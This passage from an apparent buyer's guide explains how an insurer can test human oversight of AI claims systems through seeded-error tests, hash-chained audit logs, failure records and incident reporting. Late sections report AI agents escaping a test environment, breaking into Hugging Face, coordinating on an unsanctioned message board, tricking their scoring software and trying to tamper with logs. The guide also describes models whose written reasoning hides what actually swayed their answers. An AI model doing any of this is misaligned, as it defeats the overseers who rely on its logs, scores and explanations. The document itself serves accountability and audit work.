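Langer and colleagues extend the idea to unfair outputs, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. The insurer would face this problem if it wanted to plant unfair refusals, because its senior adjusters might agree on what the policy covers but disagree about what is fair.

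### When people approve an agent's actions

The insurer may later buy an agent that orders repairs, books surveyors and pays suppliers, asking a person for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people oversee such systems badly. Reviewers have to judge each request as an expert would, remember the agent's plan and earlier steps, and anticipate the consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Many develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced software developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan.

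Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This is a form of override rate and has the same weakness, because the 7% of requests that users refused might include every dangerous one or none of them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of their attention, but even if a vendor promises that users will approve every step, they may stop doing so within the first few months.

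The insurer can test this form of oversight too, in an isolated copy of its systems where no real money moves. An agent works through a long repair job and asks to pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The insurer records whether the supervisor stops the payment before it becomes irreversible. Harmful requests should arrive late in a session as well as early, because supervisors tire over time. The test also needs some tasks in which each action looks reasonable but the combination doesn't, such as three payments to the same builder, each just under the approval limit.

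A high catch rate per request can still leave a large risk. If a supervisor stops 90% of harmful requests and an agent makes five of them in a year, the chance of stopping all five is 59%. It may help if the agent asks for approval less often, provided it still asks before large or irreversible actions. The insurer can try both settings and compare the results.

### Whether human review is worth having

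The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies then do harm, because they make a flawed tool seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the person who was supposed to catch them. Green wants public bodies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they use it. Walter (2023) draws a similar conclusion for EU law, and would rely on human monitors only where they have proved effective for the particular use.

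A seeded error test supplies some of the evidence Green asks for, but only if the insurer is prepared to act on a bad result. Before the test, the insurer should decide what catch rate it needs for each type of claim. If it needs 80% and adjusters catch only 30% of wrongful refusals, adding a second tired adjuster is unlikely to close the gap. The insurer should then stop the system from recommending refusals, or not buy it. A good result can also mislead, because the test covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. Before the board hears the catch rate, it should hear a separate answer to Green's question of whether the tool should be making these recommendations at all.

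A second objection is that people may introduce more errors than they correct. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, like the adjusters', and combinations did worse where the AI alone was better than the people alone. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often buy AI to overcome the limits of human judgement, then ask the same humans to oversee it.

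The insurer's own test shows how review can increase the number of wrong outcomes. A system that is 97% accurate makes 3,000 errors in 100,000 recommendations. Adjusters who catch 65% of those errors correct 1,950. If they also reject 5% of the 97,000 correct recommendations, they introduce 4,850 new errors. The insurer would then have 5,900 wrong outcomes with review and 3,000 without it. At that catch rate, review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if adjusters reject fewer than about 2% of correct recommendations.

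Like the wrong-outcomes formula, these numbers include every false override as a wrong outcome and give all wrong outcomes equal weight. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined measured average performance, while Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. Oversight can reduce harm even when the reviewer and the AI together do no better on average than the AI alone. For example, an insurer might reasonably accept some extra small mistakes to prevent a few refusals that would leave families homeless.

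For each type of claim, the insurer can compare how well the system alone, adjusters alone and adjusters using the system handle the same set of closed claims. If the system alone does best on cracked windscreens, the insurer can let it pay those claims, check a sample afterwards and have adjusters spend their time on refusals and house fires.

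## Audit logs

To answer a policyholder who complains in late November about a refusal on 12 May, an insurer needs an audit log detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the decision. A seeded error test can't provide this, because it only measures how many planted errors adjusters caught over ten weeks.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators want to know which version of the model answered the customer, which instructions and settings it used, and who had approved them. At many organisations, they would have to piece this together from engineering tools, configuration files and emails.

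### What a log entry must hold

An outsider reconstructing a claim decision needs the system's input, model version and settings, retrieved sources, output and any actions. They also need to know what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer decided, when and why, and the claim's final outcome. The invented entries below are for two claims that Vendor B's system recommended refusing.

| | Claim 48213 | Claim 48377 |
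|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim form, policy, six photographs, plumber's report | Claim form, policy, four photographs, plumber's report |
| Model and settings | Claims product 4.2, upstream model of 3 March, instruction set 17 | Claims product 4.2, upstream model of 3 March, instruction set 17 |
| Sources retrieved | Clause 7.3 (gradual leaks), photographs 2 and 5 | Clause 7.3 (gradual leaks), photograph 1 |
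| Output | Refuse, 83% confidence | Refuse, 86% confidence |
| System's actions | Held the letter and queued the claim at 10:02:14 | Held the letter and queued the claim at 10:05:40 |
| What the reviewer saw | Recommendation, clause 7.3, photographs 2 and 5; opened the plumber's report at 10:41:20 | Standard review screen |
| Reviewer | Adjuster 112, personal sign-in | Claims team |
| Decision and time | Rejected at 10:46:05 | Approved at 16:30:00 |
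| Reason | "Clause does not apply", with a note that the plumber dates the burst to a single day | "Agree with recommendation" |
| Final outcome | Insurer paid €3,180 on 14 May | Insurer sent refusal letter on 12 May |

The second entry would pass a quick check because it has no blank fields. But "Claims team" is a shared account, and "standard review screen" describes what the software can display, not whether anybody looked at it. An adjuster might have studied the file for ten minutes and then chosen the first reason on the list, or somebody might have approved the whole afternoon's refusals at once. The insurer can look for other refusals timestamped 16:30:00. If it finds 38, nobody reviewed them one by one at that moment, whatever Vendor B promised in its written description.

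*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar gap at a company that set up logging partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who checked the output. Fixing this would have meant changing how users sign in, and might have conflicted with their privacy.

The first entry is much better evidence, but it shows only that adjuster 112 opened the plumber's report, not that they understood it.

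Each column in the table combines several events that the software records at different times, from the recommendation to the payment, so a shared identifier, such as the claim number, has to link them. The log should also cover changes to the system. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording approvals and exceptions alongside technical events. If Vendor B introduced instruction set 17 the day before the refusal, the insurer could then see who authorised the change and why.

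### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A vendor facing a lawsuit might be tempted to replace "Claims team" with an adjuster's name. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function, *H*, turns any data into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always give the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

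**h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))**

Here *h(i)* is the hash of entry *i*, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash in order and looks for the first mismatch. If someone has edited entry 500, its recalculated hash will differ from the stored one. If they have also replaced the stored hash, entry 501 will no longer match, because its stored hash was calculated from the original hash of entry 500.

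Nakrani (2026) reports in *AuditWeave* that the method takes only tens of microseconds per event and that the software flagged every change in 2,000 randomised trials, as expected from the mathematics.

Fast hashing also helps a dishonest vendor, because whoever controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. If each of the insurer's 100,000 claims produces 20 events a year, a year's chain has two million entries. At 50 microseconds per entry, the vendor could rebuild it in under two minutes, and the new chain would pass the check.

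An outside party therefore has to hold the latest hash. Vendor B could send it to the insurer's auditor every evening. If Vendor B later rewrote May's entries, the new chain would not contain the hashes the auditor received in May. Vendor B could still alter entries made since the last evening's hash, so a concerned buyer can ask for hourly hashes. A policyholder who distrusts both the insurer and the vendor would want someone independent of both to hold the hashes.

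The outside copy also reveals missing entries at the end of the log. An auditor who has only the log cannot rely on replaying the chain to detect them, although Ojewale and colleagues write that this can confirm that nobody has shortened the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a tool for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, reports that the tool's chain check accepts an empty log or one with the last entries removed.

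### What an intact chain can miss

A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so it cannot reveal an event that the software never logged or an entry that was false from the start. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for hash-chained agent logs, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs one coding agent keep a false record of its work. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

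Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. When the model behind SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, requested several actions in one reply, the agent's software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this and one similar fault affected 19, and each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, which are software packages for building agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

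Careful reading is not enough to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had altered the records.

| Who read the records | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

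It worked far better to check the agent's record against a second one, which the researchers kept themselves, of what passed between the model and the agent's software. In one set of runs, this check caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The insurer's bank already keeps a second record of payments, and its mail system keeps one of letters. The insurer should compare these records with Vendor B's log in both directions, because a payment without a log entry suggests that the log is missing an event, and a log entry without a payment suggests a false entry or a failed transfer.

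A second record of the review itself is harder to find. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that promises that "a person approves every external email". Its agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The agent's own log records the click, but company policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the document and is recorded on a separate server before the email is sent. That server has no such approval, so the firm broke its promise for this email, provided the server's records are complete.

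Proving that the promise was kept takes much more evidence, because the firm needs a matching approval for every email and a reliable count of the emails. If a record is missing, Zhao would have the auditor report that the question cannot be decided and name the record needed to decide it.

The insurer could apply the same idea by having its own claims software, instead of Vendor B's product, record each adjuster's approval. It can at least compare the log with its staff sign-in records. If no adjuster was signed in at 16:30:00 on 12 May, no adjuster approved claim 48377.

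### The legal minimum and the draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That list includes the identity of the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not explicitly require logs to identify the reviewer.

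The Act also sets retention periods:

| Article | Who must keep the logs | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | The provider, for logs under its control | Six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, for logs under its control | Six months |

Under both articles, the log retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change it. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page gives the text of that article, and the European Commission publishes Article 26. These rules apply from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's oversight duties.

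They probably won't cover the insurer's claims system, but six months would be too short for it anyway. A vendor that deleted logs after exactly six months would have erased the record of the 12 May refusal before the policyholder complained in late November. The insurer should instead keep logs for as long as customers can complain or sue, unless data protection law requires earlier deletion. The words "under its control" leave another gap. If only the upstream provider has a record of what its model received and returned, the vendor and the insurer may both have no duty to keep that record.

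*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* states that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors. It proposes also recording the points at which people exercised oversight and who was responsible for the final decision.

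Technical standards could fill in some detail, but they were still unfinished in autumn 2026. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are writing a general standard for AI logs. The version in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) includes human interventions among the events that should trigger a log entry, and gives a user's override as an example of an event type. It also requires documentation that justifies the choice of events to log and explains what happens when the log runs out of space.

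CEN, the European standards body, is drafting a standard to accompany the AI Act. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), would require its logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause. The draft describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, which does not necessarily include how carefully anyone reviewed its output.

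*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither the international standard nor the European one was final. By late September, Zhao found that the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was still going through approval. A vendor that advertised compliance in 2026 should say which draft it followed.

Buyers can borrow from other specifications in the meantime. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation. Whenever a system takes a security-critical action on its own initiative, the standard calls for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. *AUDITA* (2026) mentions a draft internet standard for hash-chained agent records, which maps its contents to Article 12. Logs in that format have only one writer, so a buyer would still need a second record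 to find missing events.

### What to request before signing

The insurer should ask what each field in the log means, whether it can be blank, and which software writes it. "Reviewer" might contain a personal sign-in or the name of a department. "Viewed" might mean that an adjuster opened a document or only that the screen had a link to it. Zhao also advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. If a vendor promises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record is written by something other than the system.

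The insurer needs a sample export of the log that its staff can open without the vendor's software. The export should come from the pilot or from a test system loaded with the insurer's own closed claims. A screenshot of a dashboard is not enough, because it shows only what the vendor chose to display. The insurer can then run the vendor's checking tool on two copies of the export, one with an entry changed and one with the last ten entries deleted. The tool should find the deletion if the insurer supplies the latest hash.

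The vendor should explain how long it keeps each kind of record, who can read or delete the records, how quickly the insurer can get a copy, and what happens when the contract ends. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging access to exported records as well, so that the insurer can see who has inspected them.

The insurer can test the log with a **trial reconstruction**. It should choose a few claims at random from the bank's payment records and the letters that customers received, because a sample drawn from the vendor's log cannot include a decision that the log left out. Somebody who did not work on the pilot then writes an account of each decision from the log alone, and the insurer compares these accounts with the claim files, the bank's records and the letters.

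If one decision in ten lacks a usable record, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of including none of those decisions, compared with about 4% for a sample of 30. Five cases are enough to reveal a routine failure, such as a log that never names the reviewer, so the insurer can start with five and check more if it finds no problems. The sample should include some refusals and at least one case from before a system update, because an old entry is useful only if the vendor can still say what "instruction set 16" contained.

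The person doing the reconstruction should note every question they had to ask the vendor. If reconstructing claim 48377 depends on a phone call to a particular engineer, the insurer will struggle to reconstruct claims after that engineer leaves. A vendor that cannot reconstruct its own pilot cases while trying to win the contract is unlikely to do better two years later.

### Privacy, volume and logs that others hold

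The details that make a log useful also make it sensitive. Claim files may describe injuries, debts or a family's movements, and the log shows how quickly each adjuster works. The insurer can keep the files in a more secure store and put only their hashes and locations in the log. An auditor with permission can then fetch a file and use its hash to check that nobody has changed it.

A system can delete old personal data and still verify the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive content, and the content itself is stored in separate encrypted fields that the system can erase. After that, an auditor could still confirm that adjuster 112 rejected a recommendation, but could not judge whether the rejection was right. Before it sets a deletion date, the insurer therefore has to decide how long it may need the full file.

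Vendors may object that a log would expose trade secrets, such as the instructions they give the model. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sharing version numbers, hashes and signed references instead. The insurer could then see, without reading the instructions, that they changed on 11 May. It could not tell why refusals then doubled, so in a serious dispute it may want an independent expert to read the instructions under a confidentiality agreement.

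The main problem with large logs is reviewing them. Storing two million short entries a year is cheap, but nobody will read them all, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps per task produces far more. CEN's draft of the international standard warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. The insurer could keep full detail for refusals and large payments, and less for cracked windscreen claims. It should still record every windscreen decision briefly, because otherwise it could not count them or draw a fair sample.

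The hardest records to obtain are often those that another company holds. Vendor B's log may show a call to the upstream provider's model, but only the provider knows that it switched versions that morning. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a task, no single log captures the whole decision. The insurer can ask Vendor B to save what it sends to and receives from the upstream model, and to deliver a copy of its log every night. This protects the insurer if Vendor B goes bankrupt or the two companies end up in court. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also tell auditors to check whether customers collect and review logs of their own use of a provider's interface.

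### Why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a vendor may offer this text as proof of why the system refused a claim. The model generates this text just as it generates the answer, and the text may leave out what influenced the answer. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers put hints into test questions, and models often changed their answers to match a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A claims system could similarly be influenced by a customer's postcode but write a persuasive explanation that attributes the refusal to a gradual leak.

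The 2026 experiments by Dai and colleagues examine how much readers trust an agent's account of itself. The researchers did not count an agent's own words as corroboration of what it had done, but the AI models that read the records overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond those words. When one model had to describe what happened in the 14 records that contained an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time.

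Logged reasoning can still give an investigator somewhere to start. For example, the reasoning may cite a plumber's report that the log shows the system never opened. A record of the system's actions is easier to check because payments and letters leave traces elsewhere. One US government contract clause requires such a record in summary form. But even a perfect record of actions gives only their order, and Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail does not prove that one event caused another.

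To find out whether the postcode mattered, the insurer can run the claim again with only the postcode changed. It should run both versions several times, since a model may give different answers to the same input. If refusals become much rarer with the new postcode, that is better evidence of the cause than any explanation the model wrote. The insurer can run this test only if the log contains the original input and settings, and only while the upstream provider still offers that version of the model.

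## Records of failures and near misses

An audit log contains the system's mistakes, but nobody can find them among two million entries a year without knowing where to look. A careful vendor therefore also keeps a much shorter record of the mistakes people have already found. This failure record covers all of the vendor's customers, so the insurer can use it to learn about problems that would probably not appear in a two-month pilot.

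### What a failure record contains

An incident is a failure that affected somebody, such as a wrongful refusal that reached the policyholder. A near miss is an error a reviewer caught in time. A known defect is a fault the vendor has found but not yet fixed. The record should also include complaints, and decisions that the insurer, an ombudsman or a court reversed on appeal, because some mistakes are found only when a customer objects.

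Four invented entries show the details each one needs:

| Failure | Cause | Time to detection | Who detected it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident: 14 burst-pipe claims refused as gradual leaks | New instructions stretched clause 7.3 | 28 weeks | A policyholder, who complained | Vendor rewrote the instructions; insurer reopened all 14 claims |
| Near miss: €41,000 recommended for a €4,100 repair | Misread decimal point | 6 minutes | An adjuster | Adjuster changed the sum; vendor added a check on large payments |
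| Known defect: system ignores photographs after the twentieth | Limit on file size | 5 weeks | Vendor's review team | Not yet fixed; screen warns the adjuster |
| Reversal on appeal: storm claim refused | Outdated policy wording | 4 months | An ombudsman | Insurer paid; vendor replaced the wording |

In the first entry, one policyholder complained, and someone then looked for others with the same problem. If a vendor corrected only the claim in the complaint, its record would look better, but 13 families would still be without their money.

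The longer a defect goes undetected, the more harm it does. The insurer can expect to refuse about 5,000 claims a year, or nearly 100 a week. If a defect makes 2% of those refusals wrong, it will cause about two wrongful refusals in one week and more than 50 in 28 weeks.

### Who found the failure

The most useful field in a failure record for judging human oversight is who detected the failure. The cause mostly concerns the system, while who found the failure shows which of the checks around the system worked. Oversight succeeded on that occasion if an insurance adjuster caught the error, but if a policyholder found it, the error had already got past everyone whose job was to stop it.

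Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and none of the monitoring in place had caught it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Suppose two products each handled 50,000 claims last year. The record for one lists 20 failures, of which customers found 15. The record for the other lists 60, of which customers found nine and reviewers found 51. The second product has three times as many entries, but fewer of its known mistakes reached customers. Similarly, in the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found that hospital nursing teams with better leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses felt safer reporting them.

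The 51 and the 60 both exclude errors that nobody noticed, so 51 out of 60 is not a catch rate. Appeals miss many errors. The health research group KFF found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023.

### How to read the counts

A buyer has to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Suppose Vendor A reports three incidents in 20,000 claims and Vendor B reports 12 in 400,000. Vendor A's rate is 15 per 100,000 claims and Vendor B's is 3, so Vendor B has the better record. The counts are small, but if the true rates were equal, Vendor A would have at least three of the 15 incidents only about 3% of the time.

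The comparison also assumes that both vendors notice incidents equally well. If Vendor B and its customers noticed only one in ten, the true number would be 120, or 30 per 100,000, and Vendor A could have the better product. The insurer should also ask what counts as a use. If Vendor B's 400,000 uses were mostly windscreen claims, the insurer would need a separate rate for refusals of home claims.

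A vendor may report that it checked 1,000 cases and found no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

**p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n**

For 1,000 cases, the limit is about 0.3%, which would mean 300 failures a year among the insurer's 100,000 claims. The calculation assumes the checkers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only 65%, the limit rises to about 0.46%.

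An empty record is much weaker evidence if it doesn't state how many cases were checked, because it may mean that nobody looked. The insurer can ask who is allowed to add entries, when anyone last searched for failures, and what the most recent near miss was. It can also compare the record with the logs. If the logs show that adjusters at other insurers rejected 2,000 recommendations as wrong last year, a record with no near misses is incomplete.

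### The Post Office and the Known Error Log

The Horizon scandal in Britain shows how much harm can follow when a supplier keeps a failure record that the people affected cannot see. Horizon was accounting software, with no AI in it, that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. The Post Office introduced it in 2000 in branches run by subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed and had to cover any shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall that a subpostmaster couldn't explain, the Post Office often demanded the money. It also prosecuted about 700 people over the following 15 years, and some went to prison.

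Fujitsu's support staff kept a database called the Known Error Log. An entry typically described a problem, how it appeared in a branch, and how to fix it or work around it. Separate tickets recorded the investigation of individual reports. In 2006, a Fujitsu engineer wrote in an internal email that one fault had existed for years and affected several branches most weeks.

Subpostmasters had no access to the log, and many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having their problem. English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu had such evidence, but subpostmasters had little to offer a court except their word against the computer's figures.

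A group of 555 claimants, mostly subpostmasters, sued the Post Office, which resisted handing over the log, arguing in part that Fujitsu controlled it. The two IT experts who gave evidence to the High Court (2019), Mr Coyne for the claimants and Dr Worden for the Post Office, eventually received thousands of entries. They disagreed about a great deal, but after studying the log and the tickets, they agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. An appendix to the judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years in which they occurred. The judge found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust.

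The disclosure let lawyers match an individual shortfall with a fault that Fujitsu had recorded, which changed what a court could believe about the shortfall. It also raised doubts about old convictions. According to a paper written for a Post Office board subcommittee around the time of the judgment, the Post Office might have to tell convicted postmasters about the bugs. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster, sued the Post Office and Fujitsu in 2025. His lawyers' *Claimant’s Skeleton Argument* (2026), for a hearing that January, listed the 2019 judgment as essential reading.

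The insurer could end up in the Post Office's position, refusing a family's claim based on software that another company understands better. It therefore needs to see the vendor's known defects while it is using the system, instead of after a lawsuit. Support staff wrote Fujitsu's log to help them deal with faults, and an entry did not reliably identify every branch a fault had affected. The insurer should therefore ask for a list of affected claims with each defect.

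### What the law makes vendors report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition, which covers systems that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" suggests that a provider cannot avoid reporting a harmful recommendation just because a person approved it.

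Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the deadlines:

| Type of serious incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which should give it most of the material for a failure record.

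Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet. The Commission's final guidance was due in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in summer 2026 that it had not appeared.

The duty will leave large gaps even after it takes effect. An error that an adjuster catches in time has not led to harm, so Article 73 does not require the provider to report it. The draft guidance also focuses on single systems and single events, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, although harm can build up gradually when several systems interact. The insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk, so the duty probably would not cover it at all.

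In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". These laws may cover the insurer's upstream provider, but they are unlikely to cover a company that only builds a claims product on that provider's model. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers do not have to report who detected the incident or how long detection took.

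The threshold for mandatory reporting is also high. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it.

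A buyer therefore cannot assume that a regulator holds the information the buyer needs. The buyer has to ask the vendor for its failure record, and the contract has to require the vendor to report new failures promptly.

### Public databases and outside investigations

Some failures become public without the vendor's help. A non-profit's AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, collect incidents largely from news reports. Before the first sales meeting, the insurer can search them for incidents involving the vendor, its upstream provider and similar products. It may also find examples of errors to plant in a test of its adjusters.

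These databases miss most of what a failure record should contain. A journalist will hardly ever learn of a near miss, or of a wrongful refusal that the policyholder accepted. Journalists also write more about famous companies, so a small vendor's absence from a database is very weak evidence in its favour. Because the databases do not record how often people used each system, a buyer cannot calculate failure rates from them.

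An outside investigation can go much deeper into one failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on site at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July.

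In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board. Agents cooperated for days on ways to trick the software that scored them and tried to tamper with logs. A developer could leave all of this out of the short description that California requires.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and could redact their report. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation* on the online forum LessWrong called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency for transport accidents gets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,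 METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

Few claims software vendors will receive a visit like this. But the insurer can ask any vendor about its worst failure, using some of the questions that Arnold and Llerena would ask OpenAI. How did the company detect the failure, and how long did that take? Had anything similar happened before? How soon did the company tell the people affected? If an outsider investigated, the insurer should ask to read the report and find out what the vendor was allowed to remove from it.

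### Why vendors object, and what a buyer can offer

Vendors have reasonable objections to sharing a failure record, the most serious being that a frank account of a mistake may become evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators have tried to reduce this fear. When the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with the largest general-purpose models, it made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The insurer can agree to similar wording, but it cannot promise that a court will never order either company to produce the record. Fujitsu's log eventually reached the High Court. But a vendor that knows of a defect and says nothing may face a larger claim later, from customers who kept relying on the product.

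A vendor's reputation is easier to protect. A rival's sales staff could quote a list of 60 failures to customers, so the insurer can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the record without keeping a copy. California offers its developers comparable protection. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about the reports each year (McGuireWoods, 2025).

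The vendor also owes confidentiality to its other customers. It can remove their names, give the month instead of the date, and group similar failures. This works badly for a vendor with only three customers, since anyone in the industry could guess which regional insurer mishandled hundreds of claims after a storm. The vendor could then ask that customer for permission, or let someone bound to secrecy read the full record and confirm the totals. Even a heavily anonymised summary can include the time to detection and the type of person who found each failure, because those details rarely identify anyone.

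The insurer could easily discourage the honest reporting it has asked for. Suppose the evaluation panel deducts a mark for each recorded failure. Vendor B submits a record of 60 failures and loses the contract, while Vendor A submits an empty record because it never looked for any. Before the next bid, Vendor B's sales director asks the support team to record fewer failures, and Vendor A has no reason to start looking.

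Decades ago, aviation regulators had to find ways to get people to report their own mistakes. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff, and the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The EU AI Act gives companies a weaker incentive to report their own infringements. When authorities set a fine, they must consider how they learned of the infringement and whether the company told them itself.

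A buyer can follow the same principle without excusing bad products. Vendor B should lose marks if the same defect appears three times in its record or if policyholders found most of the failures, but not merely because its reviewers recorded 51 errors they had caught. If the insurer later discovers that Vendor A knew about a serious failure and left it out of its record, the insurer should treat the omission as a worse fault than the failure.

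## Certificates and independent audits

Vendors write their own failure records, so the insurer has good reason to want a document from somebody else. Vendor A's website displays badges, including SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, and its sales representative offers them as proof that the claims system is safe. The badges give the insurer some evidence about the vendor's security and management, but an accountant or certification body can issue every one of them without finding out whether a person would catch a wrongful refusal.

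### What the common certificates cover

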